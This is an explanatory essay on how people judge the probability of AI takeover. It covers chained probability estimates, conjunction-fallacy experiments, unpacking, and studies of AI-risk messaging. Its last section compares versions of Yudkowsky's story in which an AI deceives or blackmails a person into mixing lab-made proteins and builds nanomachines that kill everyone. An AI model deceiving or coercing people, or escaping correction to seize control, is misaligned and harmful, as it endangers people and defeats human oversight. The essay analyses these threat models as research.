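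Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and conceded that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They answered that they had kept their steps general enough to cover different kinds of AGI, and that they had adjusted their conditional probabilities both up and down. In a world close to transformative AGI, they expected chip factories to be built far faster than today, but they also expected more war and regulation, because countries and workers would feel threatened.

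The 16% for running costs is a good test of this defence. A critic could say that once people had the algorithms for AGI, they would use them to design better chips and software, so costs would soon fall. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this and were pessimistic. They estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years, because the energy efficiency of chips was already close to physical limits. They may be wrong, but the disagreement is about computer hardware, and calling their estimate a fallacy doesn't settle it.

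Carlsmith recognised all three of Yudkowsky's dangers in his own report. He replied that making one direct guess, or using very few premises, is also risky, because some conclusions do require many things and this approach can hide how many.

### Adding chains together

An estimate that leaves out alternative routes can be repaired by adding them. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do this with two chains of events, using "doom" to mean human extinction or permanent disempowerment. In both chains, AI that can do all valuable work arrives (with probability p₁) and takes over the important decisions (p₂). In one chain, its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃). In the other, its goals are good at first but later go wrong, and the AI cannot be corrected (p₄). Each p is conditional on the earlier events in its chain, so:

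p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The term (1 − p₃) is the chance that the AI's goals are good at first. Including it keeps the two chains from overlapping, so their probabilities can be added without counting any outcome twice. If all four probabilities are 50%, the chain in which the goals are bad from the start contributes 12.5% and the chain in which good goals go wrong contributes 6.25%, about 19% in total. Leaving out the second chain would cut the estimate by a third.

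The equation has the same form as the example with ten routes. It can be rearranged as p₁p₂ × [1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)], which is the probability of a shared premise multiplied by the probability that at least one of two things goes wrong. If every probability is 50%, the premise has a 25% chance, so the probability of doom could not exceed 25% however many ways of going wrong Growiec and Prettner added after the takeover. They present their numbers only as illustrations. Another set of values, in which the AI is certain to arrive but a takeover is only 30% likely, also gives about 20%. People may therefore agree on the probability of doom but disagree about nearly every step leading to it.

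*AI doom is not only disjunctive* combines the two kinds of argument differently. It treats each AGI project as a chain of conditions that must all hold, and the series of projects as alternative routes to doom. For the first AGI to cause doom, it must have goals that give it a reason to take over (35%), its makers must fail to align it (25%), it must gain access to the outside world (75%) and it must be powerful enough to succeed (80%). Multiplying these probabilities gives 5.25%. But people will probably build many AGIs, and one failure could be enough, so the post puts the overall risk at about 25%.

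Twenty independent projects with a 5.25% risk each would give a total risk of 66%. The post's estimate is only 25%, even though it predicts a very large number of AGIs, because it also predicts that the projects' outcomes will be highly correlated and that later projects will be safer as people get better at alignment and use trustworthy AIs to help. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how quickly people learn from the early projects, and the post includes no calculation of that.

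People who judge such totals by intuition may set them too low. The decision-making website Farnam Street reproduces a 1974 passage in which Daniel Kahneman reports that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen, because they start from the probability of a single event and don't adjust it enough. In the example with ten routes, a person who started from the 20% chance of one route might stay well below 89%.

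Adding up routes can lead to the opposite mistake. A writer using the name TFD points out in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that slightly overestimating each of many routes can make almost anything look likely. Suppose ten routes each have a 2% chance of being the way a takeover happens, and no two can happen together. The correct total is 20%, but someone who gives each route 5% will get 50%. TFD rarely sees people do this sum. More often they just say the case is disjunctive, which leaves no figures to check. Even with figures, an error of three percentage points is hard to notice in a single route, especially just after reading a vivid story about it.

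## Experiments on how people judge detailed predictions

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether adding a detail makes a claim sound more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran the best-known experiments. In *Judgments Of and By Representativeness* (1981), they trace the work back to a 1974 study of 184 people in Jerusalem. Participants read sketches of imaginary people. A sketch might describe a man who resembled a typical cab driver but not a typical member of the Labour party. Some participants judged how likely he was to belong to the party, and others judged how likely he was to be a cab driver who belonged to it. On average, they ranked the cab driver in the party as more likely, even though every such cab driver is a party member.

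### Linda, Reagan and the dice

Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement." Of 88 undergraduates, 89% ranked the second of these as more probable than the first, as did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science, who had all taken advanced courses in probability and statistics.

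People ranking eight statements might not notice that one of them includes another, so Tversky and Kahneman tried a series of what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make the relation obvious.

| How they put the question | Participants | Share who favoured "feminist bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
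| Rate each, with the shorter one changed to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with statistics training | 36% |

The effect depends on the sketch of Linda. When Tversky and Kahneman described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked "feminist bank teller" as less probable than "bank teller". People could apply the conjunction rule, but most did not once they had a vivid person in mind.

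The Reagan problem tested predictions about real events. In the 1981 report, 93 people without statistical training ranked four things that President Reagan might do that year, with 1 as the most likely. The average rank was 1.5 for cutting federal support to local government, 3.3 for supporting unwed mothers, and 2.9 for doing both. Of the participants, 68% ranked doing both above supporting unwed mothers, even though they saw the two predictions together. The same people made a similar mistake about the tennis player Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title. Supposing that he reached the next final, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set.

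The dice problem has a correct answer that anyone can calculate. It uses a die with four green faces and two red ones, which someone will roll 20 times. Participants chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it appeared on successive rolls. The two that matter are:

- red, green, red, red, red
- green, red, green, red, red, red

The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green added at the front, so whenever the longer one appears, the shorter one does too. The added green lowers the probability by a third, because the die shows green only two times in three. Five given rolls have a 0.8% chance of matching the shorter sequence, and six given rolls have a 0.5% chance of matching the longer one. But the longer sequence has a higher proportion of green, so it looks more like what a mostly green die would produce. Tversky and Kahneman gave the problem to 260 students, about half of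 whom played for real money. Of those playing for money, 65% chose the longer sequence, as did 62% of the others.

Explanations helped much more with the dice problem than with the Linda problem. Of 88 students who read an argument for each dice sequence, 76% accepted the correct one. Of 58 students who read similar arguments about Linda, 65% were more convinced by the incorrect one, which was based on her resembling a feminist more than a bank teller. A takeover story is more like the Linda problem, since it has characters and motives but no proportions to calculate.

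### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations, also in 1983. The forecasters answered on a nine-step scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

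The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.

Each forecaster saw only one version, as a reader of a takeover story does. Tversky and Kahneman thought such separate judgements might reflect everyday reasoning more realistically than direct comparisons do, because people seldom see the two statements together outside experiments.

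The estimate for the longer prediction was about 3.4 times the estimate for the shorter one, but this ratio understates how inconsistent the two groups' estimates were. Raising the probability of a suspension to 0.47% would make them consistent only if every suspension came with an invasion of Poland. If half of all suspensions happened without an invasion, the probability of a suspension should be twice that of an invasion and suspension together, or 0.94%, which is nearly seven times the first group's estimate.

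The experiment doesn't show which group was less accurate. Reading about the invasion may have led forecasters to overestimate the probability, or it may have reminded them of a cause that the other group overlooked. Neither event happened in 1983, but both groups expected that, so the outcome doesn't show which group was closer.

Other predictions produced smaller gaps than the Polish example, which is the one people usually retell. The forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22% by itself and 0.36% together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this gap was smaller because a fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices. In April 1982 they had asked 245 students about a flood in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. The students gave 2.2% to such a flood somewhere in North America and 3.1% to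 one caused by an earthquake in California.

### Judging by how typical something seems

Tversky and Kahneman explained these results by representativeness, the tendency to judge how probable something is by how typical it seems. In *Subjective Probability*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) had proposed that people judge an event's probability by how closely it resembles the population it comes from and how well it reflects the process that produces it. Linda resembles a feminist, so a statement about her seems to fit her better when it adds that she is one. Reagan seemed like a president who would cut spending, so adding the cuts made a prediction about him seem more typical of him.

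Something can seem typical of a group without being common in it. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of Stanford students which was more representative of a female student there, weighing between 124 and 125 pounds or weighing more than 135, and 68% chose the narrow range. In another group, 78% said that more of the women weighed over 135 pounds. These students could distinguish what was typical from what was common when the question was about numbers of people. In the Linda problem, however, one group's average ranking by probability was almost identical to another group's ranking by resemblance, with a correlation of 0.98.

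A detail can also make a prediction more convincing by supplying a cause, as the invasion of Poland does. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey. Of these students, 58% wrongly thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. In another version, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., whose age could not help explain Mr F.'s heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%.

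Some of these results don't fit the idea, adopted in Yudkowsky's essay, that people average the likelihoods of the two claims. An average lies between the things averaged, as Reagan's 2.9 does, but 48% of 96 students thought a runner was more likely to both run a fast second half-mile and finish the mile in under four minutes than to do either one. Each achievement makes the other more likely, and the students seem to have judged how well the two fitted together.

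In the 1981 report, Tversky and Kahneman applied this explanation to forecasts in general. They thought a detailed scenario can match people's idea of how the world works better than a bare forecast does, and that this was a primary reason for the "unwarranted appeal of detailed scenarios". However, they had tested single predictions and inferred that the explanation extended to long scenarios.

### Whether participants misunderstood the question

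Critics have objected that many participants may have answered a different, sensible question. Someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" might take the shorter statement to imply that she is not a feminist. "Probable" can also mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and the feminist bank teller is arguably the more plausible description.

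Tversky and Kahneman accepted that this could happen. They had found that people thought a college athlete more likely to become a gym teacher than a teacher, but they gave the result little weight because "teacher" may suggest someone who teaches other subjects. They took more care in a study of 103 doctors, who ranked patients' possible symptoms by likelihood. In one problem, the patient was a woman with a blood clot in her lung, for which shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis is not. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked a typical and an untypical symptom together as more likely than the untypical one. The instructions said that patients could have several of the symptoms. The researchers asked 62 of the doctors about this afterwards, and 60 confirmed that they had not taken a symptom to be the patient's only one.

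The objection about "probable" doesn't apply to the dice problem, which never uses the word. The other objection is that people take the shorter prediction to rule out the added detail. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the website LessWrong, points out that in the Polish experiment, the forecasters who read only about a suspension could not have taken it to mean a suspension without an invasion, since nobody had mentioned an invasion to them.

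Even so, misunderstanding probably explains part of the effect. One participant in the Linda studies accepted the conjunction rule but said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Tversky and Kahneman also noted that if someone asked what Linda was doing now, "feminist bank teller" would be a better answer than "bank teller", because it is more informative and not much less likely to be true. A researcher asked how AI would take over is answering a similar question, and a listener makes a mistake by treating the usefulness of a detailed answer as a sign that the answer is probable.

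People make this error much less often when asked how many people belong to each group. In another version of the health survey, 65% of 147 students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman instead asked 117 students how many of 100 men belonged to each group, 25% made the error. When they also asked for the number of men over 55, 11% of 360 students made it. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting people makes it easier to see that one group is inside the other. Critics think it also removes the ambiguity, since "how many" has only one meaning. A reader could try this with a takeover story by imagining 100 possible futures and estimating in how many AI takes over, and then in how many it does so with a virus.

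### Whether the error is only noise

Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, argue that people reason according to probability theory but make random errors along the way. In their model, a person estimates how likely something is by recalling a sample of past episodes and counting those in which it happened. Each time, there is a small chance d of misreading the memory, so that an episode without the event counts as one with it, or the reverse. If the true probability is P, the average estimate will be:

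(1 − 2d) × P + d

Suppose d is 10% and an event has a true probability of 5%, or 4% with an added detail. The average estimates will be 14% and 13.2%, which are so close that random variation will often give the detailed version the higher estimate. The model therefore predicts that errors are most common when the detail lowers the probability only slightly, and Costello and Watts report that this is the usual finding. In a 1996 study by Fisk and Pidgeon, the error rate was as high as 85% when an unlikely claim was paired with a likely one, and as low as 10% when both were unlikely.

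They also cite a 1991 study by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen. Some of its questions were about the eyes and hair colour of aliens on imaginary planets, about whom nobody could have a stereotype. Others joined statements about two people, as in "Linda is active in the feminist movement and Bill plays jazz for a hobby", so no single person could fit the description. People made the error about as often on these questions as on the standard ones, which is strong evidence that representativeness can't be the whole explanation.

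But random error does not easily explain the Istanbul forecasters' estimates. In the original version of the model, the detailed claim can't have a higher average estimate than the simple one, so no more than half of people should make the error on any problem. Costello and Watts extended the model to explain error rates of 80% or more. The forecasters' average estimate for the detailed claim was more than three times their average for the simple one, which noise of the original kind would not produce. The difference between random error and bias matters in practice because averaging many readers' estimates would remove most of a random error but leave a shared bias.

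### Whether it is an error at all

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, defend the participants' judgements. They argue that the usual probability calculations suit games of chance, where everyone knows how the dice work and a result teaches them nothing new, but that in ordinary life people expect to learn from what happens. If a coin lands heads many times in a row, for example, a sensible person begins to suspect that it is biased. They propose that people often judge an outcome to be more likely the less it would surprise them or force them to revise their beliefs.

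An added detail can reduce surprise. Four heads in a row look more suspicious than four heads followed by two tails, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one. Maguire and colleagues prove that, on their measure of surprise, there is always some combination of events that is less surprising than one of its parts. They also tested the conjunction effect, people's tendency to judge a combination more likely than one of its parts. The effect shrank in one experiment after they reworded the problems to leave nothing to learn, and in another after participants had learned how the process in the problem worked.

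Many people may well be doing this. Linda's becoming a bank teller is puzzling, and hearing that she is still a feminist makes it less so. An AI takeover is also puzzling until someone explains how it might happen. But a detail can make an outcome less surprising without making it more probable, and the conjunction rule still holds for probability when people are learning. Even if they suspect a coin is biased, four heads followed by two tails can't be more probable than four heads at the start, because the longer sequence includes the shorter one. Tversky and Kahneman had already remarked in 1983 that it would be absurd to bet on the less surprising outcome in such a pair. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI takeover is making a kind of bet, and needs to know how probable a takeover is.

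### From one sentence to a whole story

Researchers have reproduced the conjunction fallacy many times, but they have recorded its size less carefully. Veloz and Sobetska (2024), in *Analyzing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact*, reviewed 4,080 papers published up to 2016 that cite the 1983 study. Of these, 272 included experiments on probability estimates, and only 37 reported estimates for each of the two claims and for both together. Many of the others reported only the share of people who made the error, so it is hard to say how much probability a typical detail wrongly adds.

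The 37 papers also contain almost no data on events that people consider less than 10% likely. Many readers would put an AI takeover in that range, and nearly any particular takeover story belongs there. The forecasters in Istanbul gave estimates below 1%, but nobody asked them how likely the invasion of Poland was by itself.

The predictions in these experiments are also a sentence or two long, and most add a single detail. A takeover story may add dozens, and these experiments don't show whether the effect keeps growing, levels off or reverses as a reader gets tired or suspicious. Tversky and Kahneman chose their problems to produce the error and warned that the results don't establish how common it is elsewhere.

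The participants were also judging familiar things. A forecaster in 1982 already knew about Poland and needed no argument that the Soviet Union could invade it. Takeover stories involve machines that nobody has built. Their writers also often give reasons to think each step is possible, whereas the added detail that Linda is active in the feminist movement gives no reason to think she works in a bank.

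The experiments show that a detail can make a prediction seem more probable when it fits what people already believe, and that expertise is little protection when people see only one version. A detail that doesn't fit has much less of this effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a man called Bill, who seemed dull and unimaginative. People thought it likely that he was bored by music, but they didn't make the usual error when they judged whether he was bored by music and played jazz for a hobby. In a takeover story, a detail that seems natural to a programmer can seem as odd to a chemist as Bill playing jazz.

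## Experiments on which details convince and which put people off

Tversky and Kahneman's experiments help explain why people find a detailed prediction convincing, but not why a detail would turn someone against the general claim. A chemist who finds molecular nanotechnology absurd could reject the nanotechnology story without changing her estimate of the general claim. If leplen was right that such stories damage the case for worrying about AI, some listeners must also become less convinced of the general claim. Other experiments are more relevant to this problem because they measured how likely people thought an event was after they had imagined it, seen a list of ways it could happen, or read a story about it.

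### Events that are easy or hard to imagine

Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) that people tended to expect the result they had imagined. Everyone already knew that either man could win, so the exercise did not alert anyone to a new possibility, whereas a story about a virus might.

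Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, found the same effect for events in people's own lives, such as being arrested or winning a contest. They also tested whether imagining something changes behaviour. They told some householders about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, and about 47% of the second.

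Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, while others read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Compared with students who only read about the same symptoms, those who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

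The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, and take difficulty imagining it as a sign that it won't happen. A reader who tries to picture molecule-sized machines assembling a weapon may have the same trouble as the students who tried to imagine an inflamed liver. A power cut is much easier to picture. But some things that are hard to imagine are common, such as liver disease.

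The difficulty of thinking of examples can also influence people's judgment more than the number they think of. Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. Most people could think of twelve, but it was harder, and those who did rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six. Asking a sceptic for a dozen ways AI could take over might therefore make a takeover seem less likely to her, even if she thought of all twelve.

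### Adding examples to a general claim

A takeover story can also work as an example of the general claim. Someone may say that AI systems could take over "with a virus, a cyberattack or some other method". Psychologists call this unpacking, which means replacing a general description of an event with a list of particular ways it could occur. Because the list ends with "some other method", the claim covers the same futures as "AI systems could take over" and is equally probable, but people's estimates of its probability often change.

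Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is:

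P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

For example, a reader might give "AI takes over" a support of 1 and "humans keep control" a support of 9, which makes a takeover 10% likely. If a list of methods raises the support for a takeover to 2, her estimate rises to 2 out of 11, or about 18%. Unpacking the alternative lowers the estimate. If a sceptic's list of ways for humans to keep control doubles the support for that side from 9 to 18, her original 10% falls to about 5%.

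Tversky and Koehler's best-known figures are for causes of death. One group estimated that 18% of deaths in the United States were from cancer, 22% from heart attacks and 33% from other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. Another group estimated 58% for natural causes as a whole. The two totals should have been the same, because the three categories cover all natural causes. Adding up separate estimates for ten routes to a takeover could inflate the total in the same way, as TFD warned.

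Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. In a 2012 experiment, 32 men who had planned searches for missing people considered an invented case. Those who first thought about five ways the missing person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that he had left than those who first thought about ways he could still be inside.

*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) compared people's estimates for general descriptions with their estimates for lists that covered the same events. Listing typical examples had no effect on the estimates, but listing atypical ones lowered them. This conflicts with support theory, in which a list can raise the support for a claim, by reminding people of a possibility they had forgotten or drawing attention to one they knew about, but shouldn't lower it.

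In earlier work by some of the same researchers, for example, students thought that death from "a natural cause" was more likely than death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". The suggested explanation is that people interpret a general description as if it meant only its typical cases. "A natural cause" makes them think of cancer and heart disease. The longer description makes them think of asthma and flu, which kill fewer people, and they don't give enough weight to the "other" causes.

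These results are compatible with the figures for causes of death, because Tversky and Koehler got their 73% by adding up three separate estimates, while Sloman and colleagues asked for a single estimate of a whole list. Someone who has just heard a takeover story and is asked whether AI will take over makes a single estimate, as Sloman's participants did.

This could explain why the nanotechnology story puts some people off. A chemist asked whether AI might take over by some means may think first of hacked computer networks or autonomous weapons. If she is asked instead whether it might take over "with nanotechnology or by some other means", she may think mostly about nanotechnology and give the general claim a lower probability. A programmer who has read Drexler may regard nanotechnology as a typical tool for a superintelligence, in which case the example would not lower his estimate. But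 if Sloman and colleagues are right about typical examples, it might not raise his estimate either.

Nobody has tested this explanation, and there is reason to doubt that it applies to AI takeover stories. Asthma does kill people, so the students only had to judge how often, but a chemist may think that the nanotechnology in a takeover story is impossible. She may then trust the person telling it less and discount their other claims about AI, which could be sensible if she had no other way to check the argument.

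Added detail can also put people off by making a claim more complicated. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, ran six studies and found that unpacking an event can often make it seem less likely, especially when people could already easily think of the details. Their evidence suggests that the longer description is harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. If so, even a typical example can lower an estimate of the event's probability. For instance, a computer security expert who reads three pages on how an AI breaks into a network has more to follow but learns nothing new about whether the break-in is possible.

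A lack of evidence on either side can have a similar result. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz describe conditions under which people's estimates for all the possible outcomes add up to less than 100%. They connect this to how much supporting evidence people bring to mind for each outcome. A reader who knows almost nothing about molecular machines might give a low probability both to their working and to their failing. Asking her for both estimates would show that the first reflects how little she knows.

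### Absorbing stories and vivid messages

Most of these experiments used descriptions of a sentence or less. Research on longer stories has focused on what psychologists call transportation, the feeling of being caught up in a story and losing track of one's surroundings. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Green and Brock gave people a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a young girl at a shopping mall. The more transported readers were, the more their beliefs agreed with the story, such as beliefs about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Labeling the story as fiction instead of fact made little difference.

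Green and Brock also asked readers to circle anything in the text that rang false, and absorbed readers circled less. Absorption may make people less critical, or people who notice false notes may find it harder to become absorbed. A reader absorbed in the nanotechnology story may overlook doubtful chemistry, while a chemist who stops at the first doubtful sentence may never become absorbed.

In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), Taylor and Thompson reviewed experiments that compared vivid messages with dull ones, and found that most showed no difference in persuasion. Concrete language and pictures often failed to help, but accounts of individual cases were often more persuasive than statistics.

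When a vivid story changes beliefs, the change may not last. Sjöberg and Engelberg reported in 2010 that people's beliefs about risk had changed immediately after they watched films about dramatic dangers. Some people thought the dangers were greater and others thought them smaller, but the changes had faded after ten days.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a study of AI stories that each described harm to a particular person. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was invented and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. This suggests that a story about AI can be persuasive even if nothing like it has happened. But the stories also differed in the kind of harm, so the nerve agent story may have been more compelling because it was more frightening.

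People may find a story more immediate if it is about their own lives. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a system in which a person and an AI write a story together about how a distant policy risk might affect that person. The stories made the risks feel closer, but they changed which policies people supported only on some subjects. Each experiment compared the system with only one ready-made story, so it isn't clear whether the personal details or the act of writing made the difference. *The As-If Machine* also warns that "more specificity is not always more credible", and that a participant can take the story in a direction where a previously plausible detail no longer fits.

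### Tests of messages about AI risk

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how reading about AI catastrophe affects what people believe. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about threats to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

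The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the evidence for an effect was weak after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent evidence that it does. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

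This is good evidence that a few sentences about catastrophe can slightly change what people think AI could do. It doesn't show which details help, because Hoes and Gilardi did not compare different ways a catastrophe could happen.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI and other severe harms to society, and questioned them before and afterwards. The readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and became less confident that safety testing works. The evidence for the first change was extremely strong, as the answers were about 147,000 times more probable if the readers' views had changed than if they had not. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is the question closest to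 the general claim.

The group of 97 had no comparison group for these changes, and the questions about safety testing were different before and after the reading, which could explain part of the change in those answers. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI that either used human terms, such as how AI models "think", or avoided them. The wording made little or no difference to their views. Hou and colleagues concluded that the content of a text may matter more than its style.

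People who already know the arguments seem harder to persuade. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause extinction, followed by a conversation that included counterarguments, and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people surveyed before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

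| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Gave a higher probability afterwards | No change | Gave a lower one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

One would expect this pattern if arguments and examples change people's minds mainly by telling them something new. But people who are new to a subject may also have weaker opinions that are easier to change. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after the talk. Only two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to show that the talk put experts off.

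*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to testing a vivid story against a plainer argument. Severin Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and randomly assigned each person one of four readings. One was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Another was a summary of the dangers by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The other two were an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy and a *Wired* article on AI that did not mention existential risk.

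The readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the four readings had similar effects. Participants found Russell's summary the most plausible and convincing. One participant, asked what was wrong with the assigned reading, complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the last part of the survey, after the reading, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The texts differed in author, subject and argument as well as vividness.

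*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* found that expert authority was not persuasive by itself. The argument from expert opinion did worse than any other at raising people's estimates of the danger. This needn't conflict with the good reception of Russell's summary, since he gave reasons for his concern, whereas the argument from expert opinion asks people to accept a conclusion because experts hold it.

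Campaigners have instead tested what would make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. One message told a small story about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. It did so badly that it pulled down the average for the mental health theme.

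Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, think existential risk does badly partly because people can't relate it to their own lives. Their example is swarms of nanomachines taking people apart molecule by molecule, which has no precedent in human experience. Their survey doesn't test this explanation, because it ranks whole themes. Someone might also find a takeover quite likely and still be more willing to sign a petition about jobs.

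No known experiment has compared a nanotechnology takeover story with a plainer one. Researchers could give one group the general claim alone, a second group the claim with a nanotechnology story, and a third the claim with a hacking story of the same length. They would then ask everyone how likely a takeover by any means is and how much they trust the writer. If atypical examples make the claim less believable, the nanotechnology group should give the lowest estimates, mainly because of readers who find nanotechnology an odd choice. If complexity makes it less believable, both stories should lower the estimates of people who already know the route. If readers are judging the writer, their trust should fall along with their estimates. The experiment would need both chemists and programmers, because an average over all readers could hide a story that persuades one profession and repels the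 other.

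## The nanotechnology takeover story, taken apart detail by detail

Yudkowsky has been publishing versions of the nanotechnology story since 2006. The details differ but the conclusion stays the same, so comparing the versions helps show which details his argument depends on.

### Three versions of the story

An early version appears in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky's chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes (draft version, Yudkowsky 2006). In this version, an AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs. It emails orders to commercial laboratories and gets someone to mix what they send, through payment, blackmail or deception. The mixture forms a primitive machine that takes instructions, perhaps through sound. The AI uses this machine to build better ones until it has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined this taking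 about a week.

He presented the plan as only the one he had thought of. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would fit more than 19,000 years of thinking into that week, and might come up with something better. His main point was that an AI would want what he called rapid infrastructure, a way to change the physical world on a large scale and at its own speed. Molecular nanotechnology was his chief candidate because its basic operations would be fast and its parts, atoms, are everywhere. The story ends with the AI using its machines to rearrange matter, including people, to suit its goals, without a separate attack on humanity.

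In 2023, a LessWrong commenter quoted another version, which was at least about ten years old by then. In it, a superintelligence ignores money and looks for the fastest route to power in the physical world. It starts with proteins and works through several generations of nanotechnology to reach machines made of "diamondoid", a term nanotechnology enthusiasts use for diamond and other very strong, stiff materials. This version also ends before any attack. Yudkowsky thought it hardly mattered what came next, since an AI with such machines would need nothing more advanced.

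*AGI Ruin*, a 2022 post, adds an ending. The AI's machines are now "diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and common elements in the air. They ride the jet stream around the world, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment.

| Detail | 2006 draft and 2008 chapter | Around 2013 or earlier | *AGI Ruin* (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories make proteins to order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
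| A paid or deceived person mixes them | Yes | No | Yes |
| The first machine takes instructions through sound | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| The whole process takes about a week | Yes | No | No |
| The final machines are diamond-like | No | Yes | Yes |
| They spread on the jet stream | No | No | Yes |
| They hide, then all strike at once | No | No | Yes |

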